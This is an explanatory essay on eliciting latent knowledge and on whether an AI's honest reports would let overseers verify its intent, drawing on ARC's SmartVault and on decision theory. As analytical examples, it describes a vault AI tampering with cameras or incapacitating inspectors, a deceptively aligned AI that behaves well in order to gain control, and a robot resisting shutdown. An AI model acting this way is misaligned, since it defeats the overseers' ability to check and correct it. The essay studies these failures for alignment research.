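# Would eliciting an AI system's latent knowledge be enough to verify its intent?

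## What eliciting latent knowledge means and what a solution would provide

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows about the world, including things its overseers cannot observe. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation. They ranked ELK among the most exciting open problems in alignment theory.

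An AI system that hides nothing about the world might still pursue an outcome its overseers would hate. Whether they could discover this from honest answers about the world depends on what counts as a solution to ELK, and ARC's definition is considerably narrower than the name suggests.

"Latent" means hidden from the person who asks. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a system can know things its overseers don't, even if its sensors are no better than theirs. They describe a drone that streams its camera and LiDAR (laser range-finder) feeds to a human operator, so both receive the same data. The operator cannot interpret the cloud of laser points, but the drone's software uses it to work out how big an object is and how far away.

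### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators designed to keep a diamond safe. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the actuators against a clever thief, so an AI system operates them instead. The system's predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries out those actions. Its planner searches through many action sequences and executes the one with the best forecast. To score the forecasts, the planner uses another model, which is trained to imitate human evaluators' judgements of how good the forecast videos look.

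The evaluators do not have to follow the actions, and they can't follow the more elaborate sequences. This makes the design attractive but also creates a problem. One plan stops the thief, while another swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or tampers with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. If the videos look the same, nothing in the search favors the plan that stops the thief.

More sensors would help for a while. ARC discusses cameras that watch one another and people who inspect the vault and write a report. Christiano and colleagues doubt that such measures would work against a sufficiently capable system. In the worst case they consider, the system could incapacitate the inspectors and write the report in their place. They also dislike that the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the security system.

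If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after an intricate swap, it must in some way have represented the swap. The proposal is therefore to train another component, the reporter, and ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the answer is no, the evaluators reject the plan, even if the video looks good and they don't know how the trick worked.

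ARC pictures the reporter as a second "head" on the predictor's network. It shares the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on, and adds a little of its own to answer questions. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), written for general readers, explains why this might work even in a badly behaved system. The new head is trained separately to answer truthfully but draws on the same memory as the part that picks actions, so honest answers would not depend on that part's cooperation.

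### Two reporters with the same training answers

People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. ARC's first proposal is to have a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can follow everything that happens, including some clumsy tampering. They then train the reporter on their answers and hope it keeps answering honestly in cases they can't follow. But two very different reporters fit those answers.

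To describe the direct translator and the human simulator, ARC assumes that the predictor and the human each make inferences with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for every position in space, whose value is whatever occupies that position. The human's net has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" or "in a robber's pack". A direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's positions and sets the human's variable to match, which gives what the person should believe. A human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person would believe based on those.

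An appendix to ARC's report makes the contrast exact with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step according to fixed rules. The predictor knows the rules and holds a probability distribution over entire histories of the grid. People see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object that sit still, flicker or drift about. Someone asks whether a certain object is at a certain place at a certain time. Write P(w) for the probability that the predictor gives to a history w in the light of the observations so far. Let T(w) be 1 if w contains the pattern of cells that makes up the object, there and then, and 0 if it does not. Let H(w) be the probability that a person would give to the object's being there after seeing the observations that w produces. Summing over all histories, the two reporters answer:

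- direct translator: Σ P(w) × T(w)
- human simulator: Σ P(w) × H(w)

Wherever people judge confidently and correctly, H(w) equals T(w) for every history that matters, so the two sums are equal. A training set of questions that people can answer contains only such cases. In the vault example, if the predictor assigns a 95% probability to a plan ending with an undetectable fake on the pedestal, the direct translator gives a 5% chance that the real diamond is there. The human simulator gives a figure close to 100%, because anyone watching the video would be almost certain the diamond was there.

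The direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, on the training questions, and it is not obvious which of them training would find. Any mistake in the human answers favours the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not. More carefully designed training data does not obviously help. ARC considers having a human operator tamper with the vault in ways that other humans would miss, and then label the results truthfully. Suppose the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. An observer who thinks of other flaws gets the answer wrong, and so does a simulation of that observer. But a reporter could simulate a more diligent person who checks all hundred. That reporter would get every label right in training and would still miss an attack that relies on physics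 no human knows.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a 2022 forum post, argues that the human simulator's fault lies in its structure, whatever its objective may be: it works out answers for itself from the inputs instead of reading them off the predictor. Describing it as a component that wants to please therefore gets the problem wrong. This reading fits ARC's definitions, which describe two computations and ascribe no desires to either. ARC does discuss trained models that themselves optimise for something, but only in an appendix, and with very little idea of how hard ELK would be for them. The distinction matters for using ELK to get at intent, because the central difficulty can arise in a system with no objectionable goal, and overcoming it need not reveal anything about goals.

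### The criterion of success, and what counts as knowing

ARC's fuller statement of the problem starts with an ordinary machine learning setup, made up of an architecture, a loss function, and an algorithm that adjusts the model to reduce the loss. A solution to ELK modifies the architecture so that the model can also answer questions in natural language, and modifies the training procedure while using a similar amount of computation. The new model must run about as fast as the old one and do about as well at the original task. Most importantly, when given a question Q, it must produce an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" to be worse than some other answer A′.

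The criterion guarantees only that the reporter won't give a worse answer when the system clearly has a better one. The reporter may still be wrong wherever the predictor is wrong, and it may give a poor answer where people could reasonably dispute whether the system knew better.

A lot hangs on the word "know", and ARC has no formal definition of it. Christiano and colleagues offer seven informal tests instead. Suppose that a model gives answer A when A′ was the better one. They take it as strong evidence that the model knew better if all of the following hold:

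1. The question is unambiguously about something "out there" in the world (call it Z).
2. A and A′ are very different answers. If they are estimates of a quantity, they lie further apart than uncertainty about the quantity would explain.
3. Z has observable effects, and the human roughly understands them.
4. The AI understands how the human uses the relevant words, and would answer correctly in cases where the human could work out Z, if correct answers there reduced its loss.
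5. Z matters to the task on which the AI trains, so that the best output depends on Z.
6. Some feature of the AI's computation reliably tracks Z, and the AI achieves a lower loss because of it.
7. In the case at hand, that same feature makes the AI's outputs score much better in the actual world, where A′ is right, than they would have scored had A been right.

The swapped diamond is meant to be an easy case. The question is about a physical object, "still in the room" and "gone" are clearly different outcomes, and a model that can predict how people talk about diamonds and rooms understands what they are asking. ARC thinks that a model that predicts a diamond on camera because the plan installs a fake very likely understands that the real one is gone.

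Under Tests 5 to 7, a system counts as knowing about Z because keeping track of Z helped it do well at its existing task. Test 1 restricts the subject matter before these tests apply. Christiano and colleagues do not claim that all seven tests are necessary for knowledge, and they concede that the final decision still rests on human judgement. They argue that more precise criteria are not yet needed, because every method they examined fails in cases where there is little doubt about what the model knows.

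### Narrow elicitation

ARC also restricts "narrow" elicitation to questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was going on. The reporter does not have to explain new concepts or settle borderline cases. It may omit important events that people do not understand and have no way to ask about.

In one of ARC's examples, someone who was sitting on a chair at 7:05 asks an AI at 7:06 whether it is the same chair. The AI's model of the world may contain no chairs, only fundamental fields that change from moment to moment. The AI should still say yes, because being the same chair is how the person explains why the thing looks as it did a minute ago. But if somebody replaced the chair with an identical-looking one, it would be unambiguously wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it.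 This is true even if the swap used principles the person could not understand.

In the other illustration, Alice asks Bob for the capital of France, and he says "Paris". She assumes that he once learned this and is answering honestly. If someone has replaced the relevant part of Bob's brain with a tiny machine that computes the answer and controls his neurons, a reporter that attributes his answer to schooling is giving a plainly false explanation. Alice then asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7 because tiny machines nudged the electrical field in one of his neurons. ARC would accept "randomness" as the explanation here, because Alice assumed only that the choice was random, and the machines don't contradict that.

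In both illustrations, the reporter has to distinguish the ordinary causal story, the one people assume when all looks well, from any other story that would look the same. It does not have to describe the other story. It could even attribute what happened to chance, as long as it does not confirm the ordinary story.

Narrow elicitation would not cover some things that overseers badly want to know. It does not guarantee an answer to "How good are the consequences of this plan?", which ARC considers far beyond its scope. Overseers also could not rely on the reporter to reveal subtle manipulation, because narrow elicitation does not distinguish noise in the environment from a clever scheme that works for reasons people do not understand. ARC imagines a ten-second advertisement, chosen by a brilliant marketer, that leads a viewer five years later to devote their time to making paperclips, with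 no step along the way that looks wrong. Christiano and colleagues still see a good chance that narrow answers are enough for deploying powerful AI safely, based on a separate argument about deferring hard questions to people's future selves.

### Facts about the world instead of motives

ARC deliberately kept motives out of the problem. Christiano and colleagues want the reporter to give "objective properties of the outside world", which they contrast with claims about what the AI is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". They write that an evaluator with an honest answer about the camera would not need to understand anything else about the AI's mental state. This choice suits their way of working, because they reject a method as soon as they can describe one case in which it clearly fails, and failure is much clearer when a diamond is missing than when a motive is disputed.

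*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the report that defined ELK, does not offer it as a test of intent. The report sets aside several matters, including the complexity of human values, the incentives of powerful optimisers, and the concepts of agency (roughly, what makes something a pursuer of goals) and corrigibility (roughly, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off). It says some of these will probably come up again while solving ELK. It also acknowledges that even a perfect version of its proposed training plan, which would be built around ELK, could produce a system that behaves well in training and seeks power after deployment.

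ELK remains unsolved as of October 2026. Finke (2026) still calls it a key problem in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* and is building better models for testing methods. Friedl and colleagues have proved that no training strategy can guarantee an honest system if its feedback depends only on behaviour.

Suppose anyway that the overseers of some AI system have a reporter that meets ARC's criterion. They can ask straightforward questions about what would happen under any plan the system might carry out, and the reporter never gives an answer that the system unambiguously knows to be worse than another. Everything that follows assumes this, and it is easy to mistake it for a stronger assumption.

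A reporter provides much less than complete access to every internal state. It translates parts of the predictor's model of the world into answers to people's questions and leaves the rest as opaque as before. In the SmartVault, this limit matters little for the planner, which can be a brute-force search with a scoring rule chosen by its builders, so its goal is already known. ARC notes that a more realistic system would involve training further models to guide the search, and that each would raise the ELK problem again. A reporter attached to the predictor doesn't show how those other models work.

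The other is an honest answer to any question. Overseers could then verify the system's intent by asking what it is trying to achieve, provided the question has an answer. ARC's criterion guarantees an honest reply only if the question has an unambiguous answer and the system knows it. ARC wrote its tests for whether a system knows something with diamonds and cameras in mind, and it is far from obvious that a question about the system's own goals would pass them.

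## What intent alignment is and what verifying it would require

The usual definition of intent alignment comes from Christiano, who in 2018 proposed calling an AI system aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. He repeated the definition, under the name "intent alignment", in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk research. His stock example of failure there is a system that wants a lot of paperclips in the long run, when humanity wants human flourishing. The principal is the person or group whose wishes the system should serve.

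The definition covers an assistant's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An assistant who buys apples because it believes the principal likes them is aligned even if the principal prefers oranges. Christiano means this *de dicto*, so the assistant aims at whatever the principal wants, and apples are only its current guess. Knowing more about the principal would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. An aligned system can still misread an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build a misaligned successor while trying to build an aligned one.

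Christiano admits that the definition is very imprecise, because neither "trying" nor "what the principal wants" has a settled meaning for an AI system. He thinks it is a mistake to assume that a system is trying to achieve whatever its training rewarded. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to say that humans are motivated to maximise it.

### The principal's values and the AI's probabilities

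Expected-utility theory offers one way to make the definition more exact. Suppose that the AI has several acts to choose from and is unsure which state of the world it is in. Write P(s) for the probability that the AI gives to state s, and U(a, s) for the value to the principal of what follows if the AI does a in that state. The expected value of an act for the principal is then

E(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

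with the sum running over all the states. An act is best under the AI's own beliefs if no other available act has a higher E(a). The probabilities are the AI's and the values are the principal's. An act can pass this test and still turn out badly, which fits Christiano's allowance for honest mistakes.

The states must also include facts about the principal, such as which fruit the principal likes. If U is defined by the principal's true tastes, buying apples in the earlier example fails the test, even though the AI was doing its best. Suppose instead that the AI assigns a probability of 0.8 to the principal liking apples and 0.2 to the principal liking oranges, and that the right fruit is worth 1 and the wrong fruit 0. Apples then have an expected value of 0.8 and oranges 0.2, so buying apples was best under the AI's own beliefs, even if the principal does not like them.

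### One open door and two motives

An AI that controls a vault door thinks a visitor has a 0.9 probability of being a guard and a 0.1 probability of being a thief. For the principal, letting in a guard is worth 10, letting in a thief is worth −50, and keeping the door shut is worth 0. Opening the door has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4, so given the AI's probabilities it is the better choice, even if the visitor turns out to be a thief.

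Another AI could have the same probabilities but assign a value of 10 to a thief getting in and 0 to everything else. For this AI, opening the door has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and keeping it shut has a value of 0, so it also opens the door. An overseer with a perfect ELK reporter would get the same answers about the visitor from both systems and would see both open the door.

"Verifying intent" could therefore mean verifying that a particular act was best under the AI's own beliefs (the single-act reading) or that the AI chose the act for the principal's sake (the motive reading). Both AIs pass on the single-act reading, but the thief-seeking AI fails on the motive reading. The motive reading is closer to Christiano's definition, since he describes alignment in terms of the assistant's motives.

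The single-act reading requires a list of the available acts, the AI's probabilities for what each would lead to, and the principal's values. ELK would help most with the probabilities. The overseers would have to supply most of the values themselves, because narrow elicitation does not cover how good a plan's consequences are. They would not need to know anything about the AI's own goal, which is not part of the sum. Even a door that opens on a coin toss would pass the test whenever the coin came up the right way.

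On the motive reading, the overseers also need to know what the AI values, or something else that explains its choices equally well. They then need a rule for inferring the outcome it was acting for from its values and beliefs. Its past behaviour is some evidence of its values, but many different goals are consistent with the same behaviour.

The extra information matters because the next visitor may look less like a guard. The table below gives the expected value of opening the door at several probabilities. Keeping it shut has a value of 0 for both the principal and the thief-seeking AI.

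| Probability that the visitor is a guard | Value of opening to the principal | Value of opening to the thief-seeking AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | −20 | 5 |
| 0.1 | −44 | 9 |

An AI that serves the principal opens the door only when the probability that the visitor is a guard is above five-sixths. The thief-seeking AI opens it whenever there is any chance of a thief, and the likelier a thief is, the more it stands to gain and the principal to lose. If the probability has been above five-sixths for every visitor so far, the two systems have identical records. An overseer who checks each act in advance would stop the thief-seeking AI the first time it tried to open the door when the probability of a guard was only 0.8, but an overseer who had stopped checking because the record looked good would get no warning.

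### The two bombers

The philosophical debate over the doctrine of double effect includes a well-known pair of cases in which the deed is the same but the intention differs. The doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, one pilot aims to kill civilians in order to weaken the enemy's resolve, while another aims at military targets and foresees that civilians will die. The number and certainty of deaths can be the same in both cases.

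In 1987, the philosopher Michael Bratman described the pilots' reasoning in more detail. Both plan to help the war effort by dropping bombs to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children in order to terrify the population. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant and knows that this will also destroy the school next door and kill the children there. He has worried a lot about their deaths and has concluded that the military gain outweighs them. Terror Bomber's plan relies on killing the children, while Strategic Bomber knows he will kill them but doesn't need their deaths for his plan to work.

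Di Nucci, in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, objects that Bratman's description leaves open whether the pilots have the same beliefs. He considers whether each pilot believes that killing the children will weaken the enemy, and whether each believes that destroying the munitions will. This gives sixteen combinations, and he sets aside twelve because at least one pilot would be irrational. The pilots agree in only one of the other four, where both think that either method would work. But if they have the same beliefs and also want the same thing, it is hard to see why they form different intentions. Di Nucci compares this to the problem of Buridan's ass, the donkey that has no reason to choose one of two equally good bales of hay over the other.

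The best explanation of both pilots' choices is that each believes only in his own method. In that case, ELK would do rather well if overseers already knew that both pilots wanted to weaken the enemy. They could ask each pilot what he expected the loss of the plant to achieve. A pilot who expects it to achieve nothing is not bombing the plant to weaken the enemy.

The pilots can show that knowing an agent's beliefs is not enough to determine its intent only if they share all relevant beliefs but value different things. Suppose both are certain that the raid will destroy the plant, kill the civilians and spread terror, and both value flying itself at −1. Strategic Bomber values the loss of the plant at 10 and the deaths at −3. Terror Bomber values the terror at 7, and the loss of the plant and the deaths themselves at 0. Each expects a net value of 6 from flying and 0 from staying on the ground,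 so both fly.

We can distinguish the two pilots by telling both that the civilians have left and seeing who still flies. Strategic Bomber then expects a value of 9 from the raid and goes ahead, while Terror Bomber expects −1 and stays home. The test works only if the pilots believe the message, which an ELK reporter could confirm if they were AI systems. The message must also change nothing else that matters to them. Terror Bomber may still fly if he thinks an empty ruin will frighten the enemy.

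The test can miss motives that contribute to a decision without settling it. In a blog post, the philosopher Pruss (2018) discusses a bomber called Alice whose target contains some military leaders and a company's chief executive. The executive's presence may be part of what motivates her even if she would drop the bomb without him there and would not drop it for him alone. Pruss suggests looking for a personal sacrifice that she would make to bomb them all but not to bomb only the military leaders.

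The same method works on the pilots. Suppose a third pilot values destroying the plant at 10 and causing terror at 1. When flying costs 1, this pilot flies whether or not the civilians are there, just as Strategic Bomber does. When flying costs 10.5, the pilot flies only if the civilians are there. A large enough set of questions could therefore reveal the motive, but someone has to find a cost at which the two pilots would act differently. Pruss also doubts whether Alice could know the answer to such a question. If she could not, an honest report from her would not establish her motive.

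Di Nucci also suggests that, if the pilots differ only in their beliefs about what works, Strategic Bomber might have bombed the school deliberately had he believed what Terror Bomber believes. The pilots would then have the same goal but different intentions, because they saw different ways of reaching it. A system's goal is what its choices are organised to bring about, and its intention is the outcome it chose a particular act to achieve. An AI may open the door to let a guard in, and its principal may be happy with that intention. Whether the AI would still let the guard in after discovering a quicker way to its goal depends on what the goal is. Overseers who want to predict behaviour in new cases need to know the goal as well as the intention behind any one act.

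People's everyday judgements of intention are also unreliable. Joshua Knobe's experiments, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, indicate that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Suppose a driver diverts a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills a workman. An observer might say that the driver intended the death if the diversion was meant to spare a rare wildflower, but not if it was meant to save five other workmen. In both cases, the workman's death does nothing to help the driver achieve that goal. Overseers who relied on intuition to judge an AI's intent could easily make the same mistake, and their judgements would then reflect how much they disliked the result.

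### Intention defined from beliefs and values

Formal definitions are meant to replace such impressions with a calculation. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from causal models, in which equations describe how some variables depend on others. It assumes an agent has an "epistemic state" with three parts: a set of causal situations the agent considers possible, a probability for each, and a utility function over complete outcomes.

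They first define intending an act, as opposed to doing it by accident. The agent must have had at least one alternative, and no alternative can have had a higher expected utility than the act. This is the earlier formula with the agent's own values in place of the principal's.

Intending an outcome is harder to define. On a simple definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the act not affected that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that this fails when an agent has two reasons to act, each sufficient on its own. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he would gain 50 units of utility from each death. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. The definition therefore absurdly implies that he intends neither death.

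Their repair is to hold several outcomes fixed at once. Write V(a) for the expected utility of act a to the agent, using its own probabilities and its own utility function. The agent intends to affect some variable by doing a if the variable belongs to a set that meets two conditions:

1. If the variables in the set took the values that a would give them, whatever the agent did, then at least one alternative act would be as good for the agent as a is now.
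2. No smaller part of the set is enough to make condition 1 true.

Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if both deaths were going to happen anyway, but he would still plant it if only one were. Both deaths therefore belong to the set, so he intends both. The second condition excludes side effects that were not part of his reasons.

This definition gives the right answers at the vault door. For the AI that serves the principal, V(open) is 4. Suppose the AI keeps the door shut, but the guard still gets in exactly when opening it would have let him in. No thief enters, so keeping the door shut is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the AI no longer has any reason to open it. It therefore intends to affect whether a guard gets in. If the thief's entry is fixed in the same way instead, keeping the door shut has an expected value of −5. That is less than 4, so the AI still has a reason to open the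 door, and it does not intend to affect whether the thief gets in. The results are reversed for the thief-seeking AI. With the guard's entry fixed, a shut door is still worth 0 and an open one 1. With the thief's entry fixed, both are worth 1.

But the calculation distinguished the two systems only because their utility functions were among the inputs. The definition derives intentions from beliefs and values, but it provides no way to find the values. Some of the other inputs could come from ELK. In the formal account by Friedl and colleagues, a question names a variable in the AI's environment, such as whether the sun was shining, and an honest AI reports what it believes about that variable. Enough of these answers would fill in the possible situations and their probabilities. The utility variable in their diagrams represents the objective chosen for training, but a trained system may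 pursue something else.

Two further inputs depend on the modeller. The first is the "reference set", the alternatives that the agent's act is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. Another job would pay the same but please his parents instead. Compared with taking no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but compared with taking the other job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money either way.

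The choice of variables matters at least as much. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one person stops it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the person's death, the agent intends only the collision, but if one variable covers both, the agent intends the death too. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest that the single variable suits an agent who cannot imagine the collision without the death. Critics of double effect call a similar difficulty the "problem of closeness". Some harms are so close to the chosen means that it is hard to say whether the agent intended them. An ELK reporter would not remove this difficulty, because it answers in terms that people understand and need not show how the AI itself divides up events.

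The last step, which picks out the result an agent intends, also faces an objection. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner choose the result with the highest expected utility among those the agent thinks its act might produce. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong with an algorithm that recommends videos and is rewarded for the time people spend watching. The algorithm can hold a user's attention with addictive videos. Sometimes, though, a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best result for the algorithm but one it cannot influence. The definition implies that the algorithm intends only this result, and not the watching it brought about with addictive videos, even though that was plainly its reason for showing them.

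### Intention defined from behaviour

Ward and colleagues keep most of the earlier approach but change what the definition holds fixed. On their account, an agent intends to cause an outcome if a different act would be just as good for the agent, provided that act were also certain to cause the outcome. For example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

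Their full definition applies to policies, which are rules for choosing an act based on what the agent observes. It holds an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where that outcome gave the agent a reason to choose its policy. This solves the problem of the sleeping user. The video would have kept playing whatever the algorithm recommended, so the algorithm did not intend the user to watch it in that case. Ward and colleagues prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, one of its decisions must actually cause that outcome in its own model of the world. At the vault, the AI that serves its principal intends to let the visitor in when he is a guard, but lets him in unintentionally when he is a thief.

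This definition still requires the agent's utility function, its causal model and a reference set of policies. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that doesn't require the utility function. They treat the agent as a map from possible changes in its environment to the policies it would adopt. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is certain to happen anyway. The test for the bombers is similar, except that the deaths become impossible instead of certain. Researchers have run related tests on language models by varying what they tell the model.

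The two definitions agree under strong conditions. The agent must be "robustly optimal", meaning that it maximises its expected utility under every possible change to the environment. It must also choose its usual policy over an alternative only if the usual policy is strictly better. The vault example shows why this second condition matters. Once the thief-seeking AI can't affect whether a thief enters, it is indifferent between an open door and a shut one. If it keeps opening the door anyway, an observer would see no change in its behaviour and wrongly conclude that it had never wanted the thief inside.

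A more serious objection is that an AI may change its behaviour for reasons unrelated to its intent. In a demonstration by Ward and colleagues, GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 at a user's request. It refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user how to make an explosive.

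Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The first is that GPT-4 did not recognise what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, C-4. They compare this to a philosophers' example in which a man driving to murder his uncle loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. The second is that GPT-4 knew all along, and naming C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, it may have taught the user intentionally.

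ELK could help decide between these explanations. Whether a text explains how to make C-4 is a question about the world with a clear answer, and an honest reporter would show whether GPT-4 knew the answer. If it did not, the first explanation is probably right. If it did, the overseers would still have to explain why one added sentence changed its behaviour, which they could not learn from facts about explosives. Ward and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far language models fit the assumption of robust optimality, and that observers must use the same causal model as the system they are studying.

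Even a correct verdict about an AI's intention may not show whether it seeks its principal's benefit as an end or only as a means, which is what the overseers most want to know. Both papers' definitions can count means as well as ends as intended. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a robot that fetches coffee intentionally acquires the beans, operates the machine and resists being switched off, because each is a step towards the coffee. An AI can likewise intend its principal's benefit as a step towards something else. Suppose a third AI at the vault wants control of the whole building, and expects the owner to grant it once enough guards have got in safely. This AI intends each guard's entry just as much as the AI that cares about the principal does.

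Alignment researchers call this deceptive alignment when the system behaves well under training or oversight so that it can pursue a different goal later. To detect it, overseers would have to learn what the AI was trying to achieve by letting the guard in, and whether it would still want to let guards in once it controlled the building.

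## Whether beliefs and observed actions determine goals

Overseers can't see an AI's goal, but they might hope to infer it from the AI's beliefs and actions. They could learn its beliefs from a solution to ELK and its actions from their own records. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent's beliefs and goal together determine its actions, so its beliefs and actions might together determine its goal.

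### An ideal case where they do

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that this inference works under ideal conditions. Their theorem is about lotteries, each of which gives a known probability to every possible outcome. It makes four demands on an agent's preferences:

1. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Its preferences do not run in a circle.
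3. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
4. If it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.

An agent with such preferences chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function U. The only other functions that yield the same preferences have the form c × U + k, with c positive. They differ from U only in unit and zero point, as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius, so the agent would make the same choices with any of them.

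Overseers could use the theorem to measure the utilities of an AI controlling the vault door. The loyal AI assigns a utility of 10 to a guard getting in, −50 to a thief getting in and 0 to a shut door. On a new scale, the overseers set the thief's entry at 0 and the guard's entry at 1. They then vary the probability that the visitor is a guard until the AI is indifferent between opening the door and keeping it shut. This happens at a probability of five-sixths, so a shut door has a utility of five-sixths on the new scale. That agrees with the original figures, since 0 lies five-sixths of the way from −50 to 10. The thief-seeking AI has no such point, because it prefers to open the door whenever there is any chance of a thief.

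### What knowing the beliefs adds

The measuring method needs the AI's own probabilities. Without ELK, overseers would have to infer both these probabilities and the AI's values from its choices, and different combinations of the two can explain the same choices.

A state of the world affects the expected value of an act only through the product P(s) × U(a, s), so doubling the probability and halving the value leaves the product unchanged. The loyal AI assigns a probability of 0.9 to the visitor being a guard and values opening the door at 4. A second AI thinks a guard and a thief are equally likely, and values a guard's entry at 18 and a thief's at −10. It also values opening the door at 4, since 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × (−10) = 4. The two AIs therefore make the same choice at this door, even though the loyal AI is more confident that the visitor is a guard and considers a thief's entry much worse.

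The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to recover both probabilities and utilities from choices, but he assumed that an outcome is worth the same in every state. Often its value depends on the state, which economists call state-dependent utility. An umbrella, for example, is worth more in the rain, so choices about umbrellas alone can't separate how likely someone thinks rain is from how much they would mind getting wet. An ELK reporter would remove this ambiguity by supplying P(s), the probability the AI assigns to each state.

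Even if the overseers knew the AI's probabilities and saw its choice at the door for every one of them, they couldn't fully determine its goals. They could work out how much better or worse the AI considers an open door than a shut one when the visitor is a thief, but not how much it likes having a thief at the door in the first place. Adding 100 to the value it places on both outcomes in the thief state would change none of its choices at the door. An AI with these values would keep thieves out as reliably as the loyal one, but it would advertise the vault to thieves if it ever got the chance.

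In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed another theory, which closes that gap by letting agents have preferences about the states themselves. It gives every proposition X a probability P(X) and a desirability D(X), which measures how much the agent would welcome the news that X is true. A proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by their probabilities. It is convenient to set the desirability of something already certain to 0.

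Preferences alone fix neither P nor D in this theory. If one pair fits an agent's preferences, so does any pair of the form

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + m × D(X))

D′(X) = c × D(X) / (1 + m × D(X))

where c is positive and m is small enough to keep 1 + m × D(X) above zero for every X. Suppose that an AI thinks the visitor equally likely to be a guard or a thief, and gives these two pieces of news desirabilities of 1 and −1. With c = 1 and m = 0.5, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the desirabilities become two-thirds and −2. The average is still zero and the order of preference is unchanged. An observer who had only the AI's preferences could not choose between a neutral view of an uncertain visitor and a gloomy view of a visitor who is probably harmless.

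A single honest answer from a reporter would be enough to choose between them. If both pairs must give the same probability to some proposition X, then 1 + m × D(X) must equal 1. Unless the AI is indifferent to learning that X is true, m must be 0. The probabilities are then exactly as reported, and the desirabilities are fixed up to their unit. So if an agent has a complete set of preferences, knowing its beliefs helps determine its goals. But the theory requires preferences about news that no act of the agent's could bring about, and a record of actions does not contain those.

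### What a record of choices contains

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a paper on what competent behaviour reveals about an agent's beliefs, notes a similar shortfall in Savage's theorem. The theorem requires a full ranking of the agent's possible acts, but a policy shows only which act the agent ranks highest. The paper adds that most current AI systems do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions about rationality.

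When an AI picks act a over act b, a rational observer who knows its beliefs learns only that

Σ P(s) × (U(a, s) − U(b, s)) ≥ 0

In the vault example, suppose letting in a guard is worth g to the AI, letting in a thief is worth t, and keeping the door shut is worth 0. If the AI opens the door when it believes the visitor is a guard with probability 0.9 and a thief with probability 0.1, then 0.9g + 0.1t is at least 0, so t is at least −9g. The loyal AI's values satisfy this (g = 10, t = −50), as do the thief-seeking AI's (g = 0, t = 10) and those of an AI with no interest in the door (g = 0, t = 0).

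A refusal is more useful. If the same AI keeps the door shut at 0.8, then 0.8g + 0.2t is at most 0, so t is at most −4g. If we set g at 10 to fix the unit, t now lies between −90 and −40. If the AI also opens at 0.84 and refuses at 0.83, t lies between −52.5 and about −48.8, which is close to the true figure. Only refusals set the upper limit, so without them the thief-seeking AI would remain possible however long the record became.

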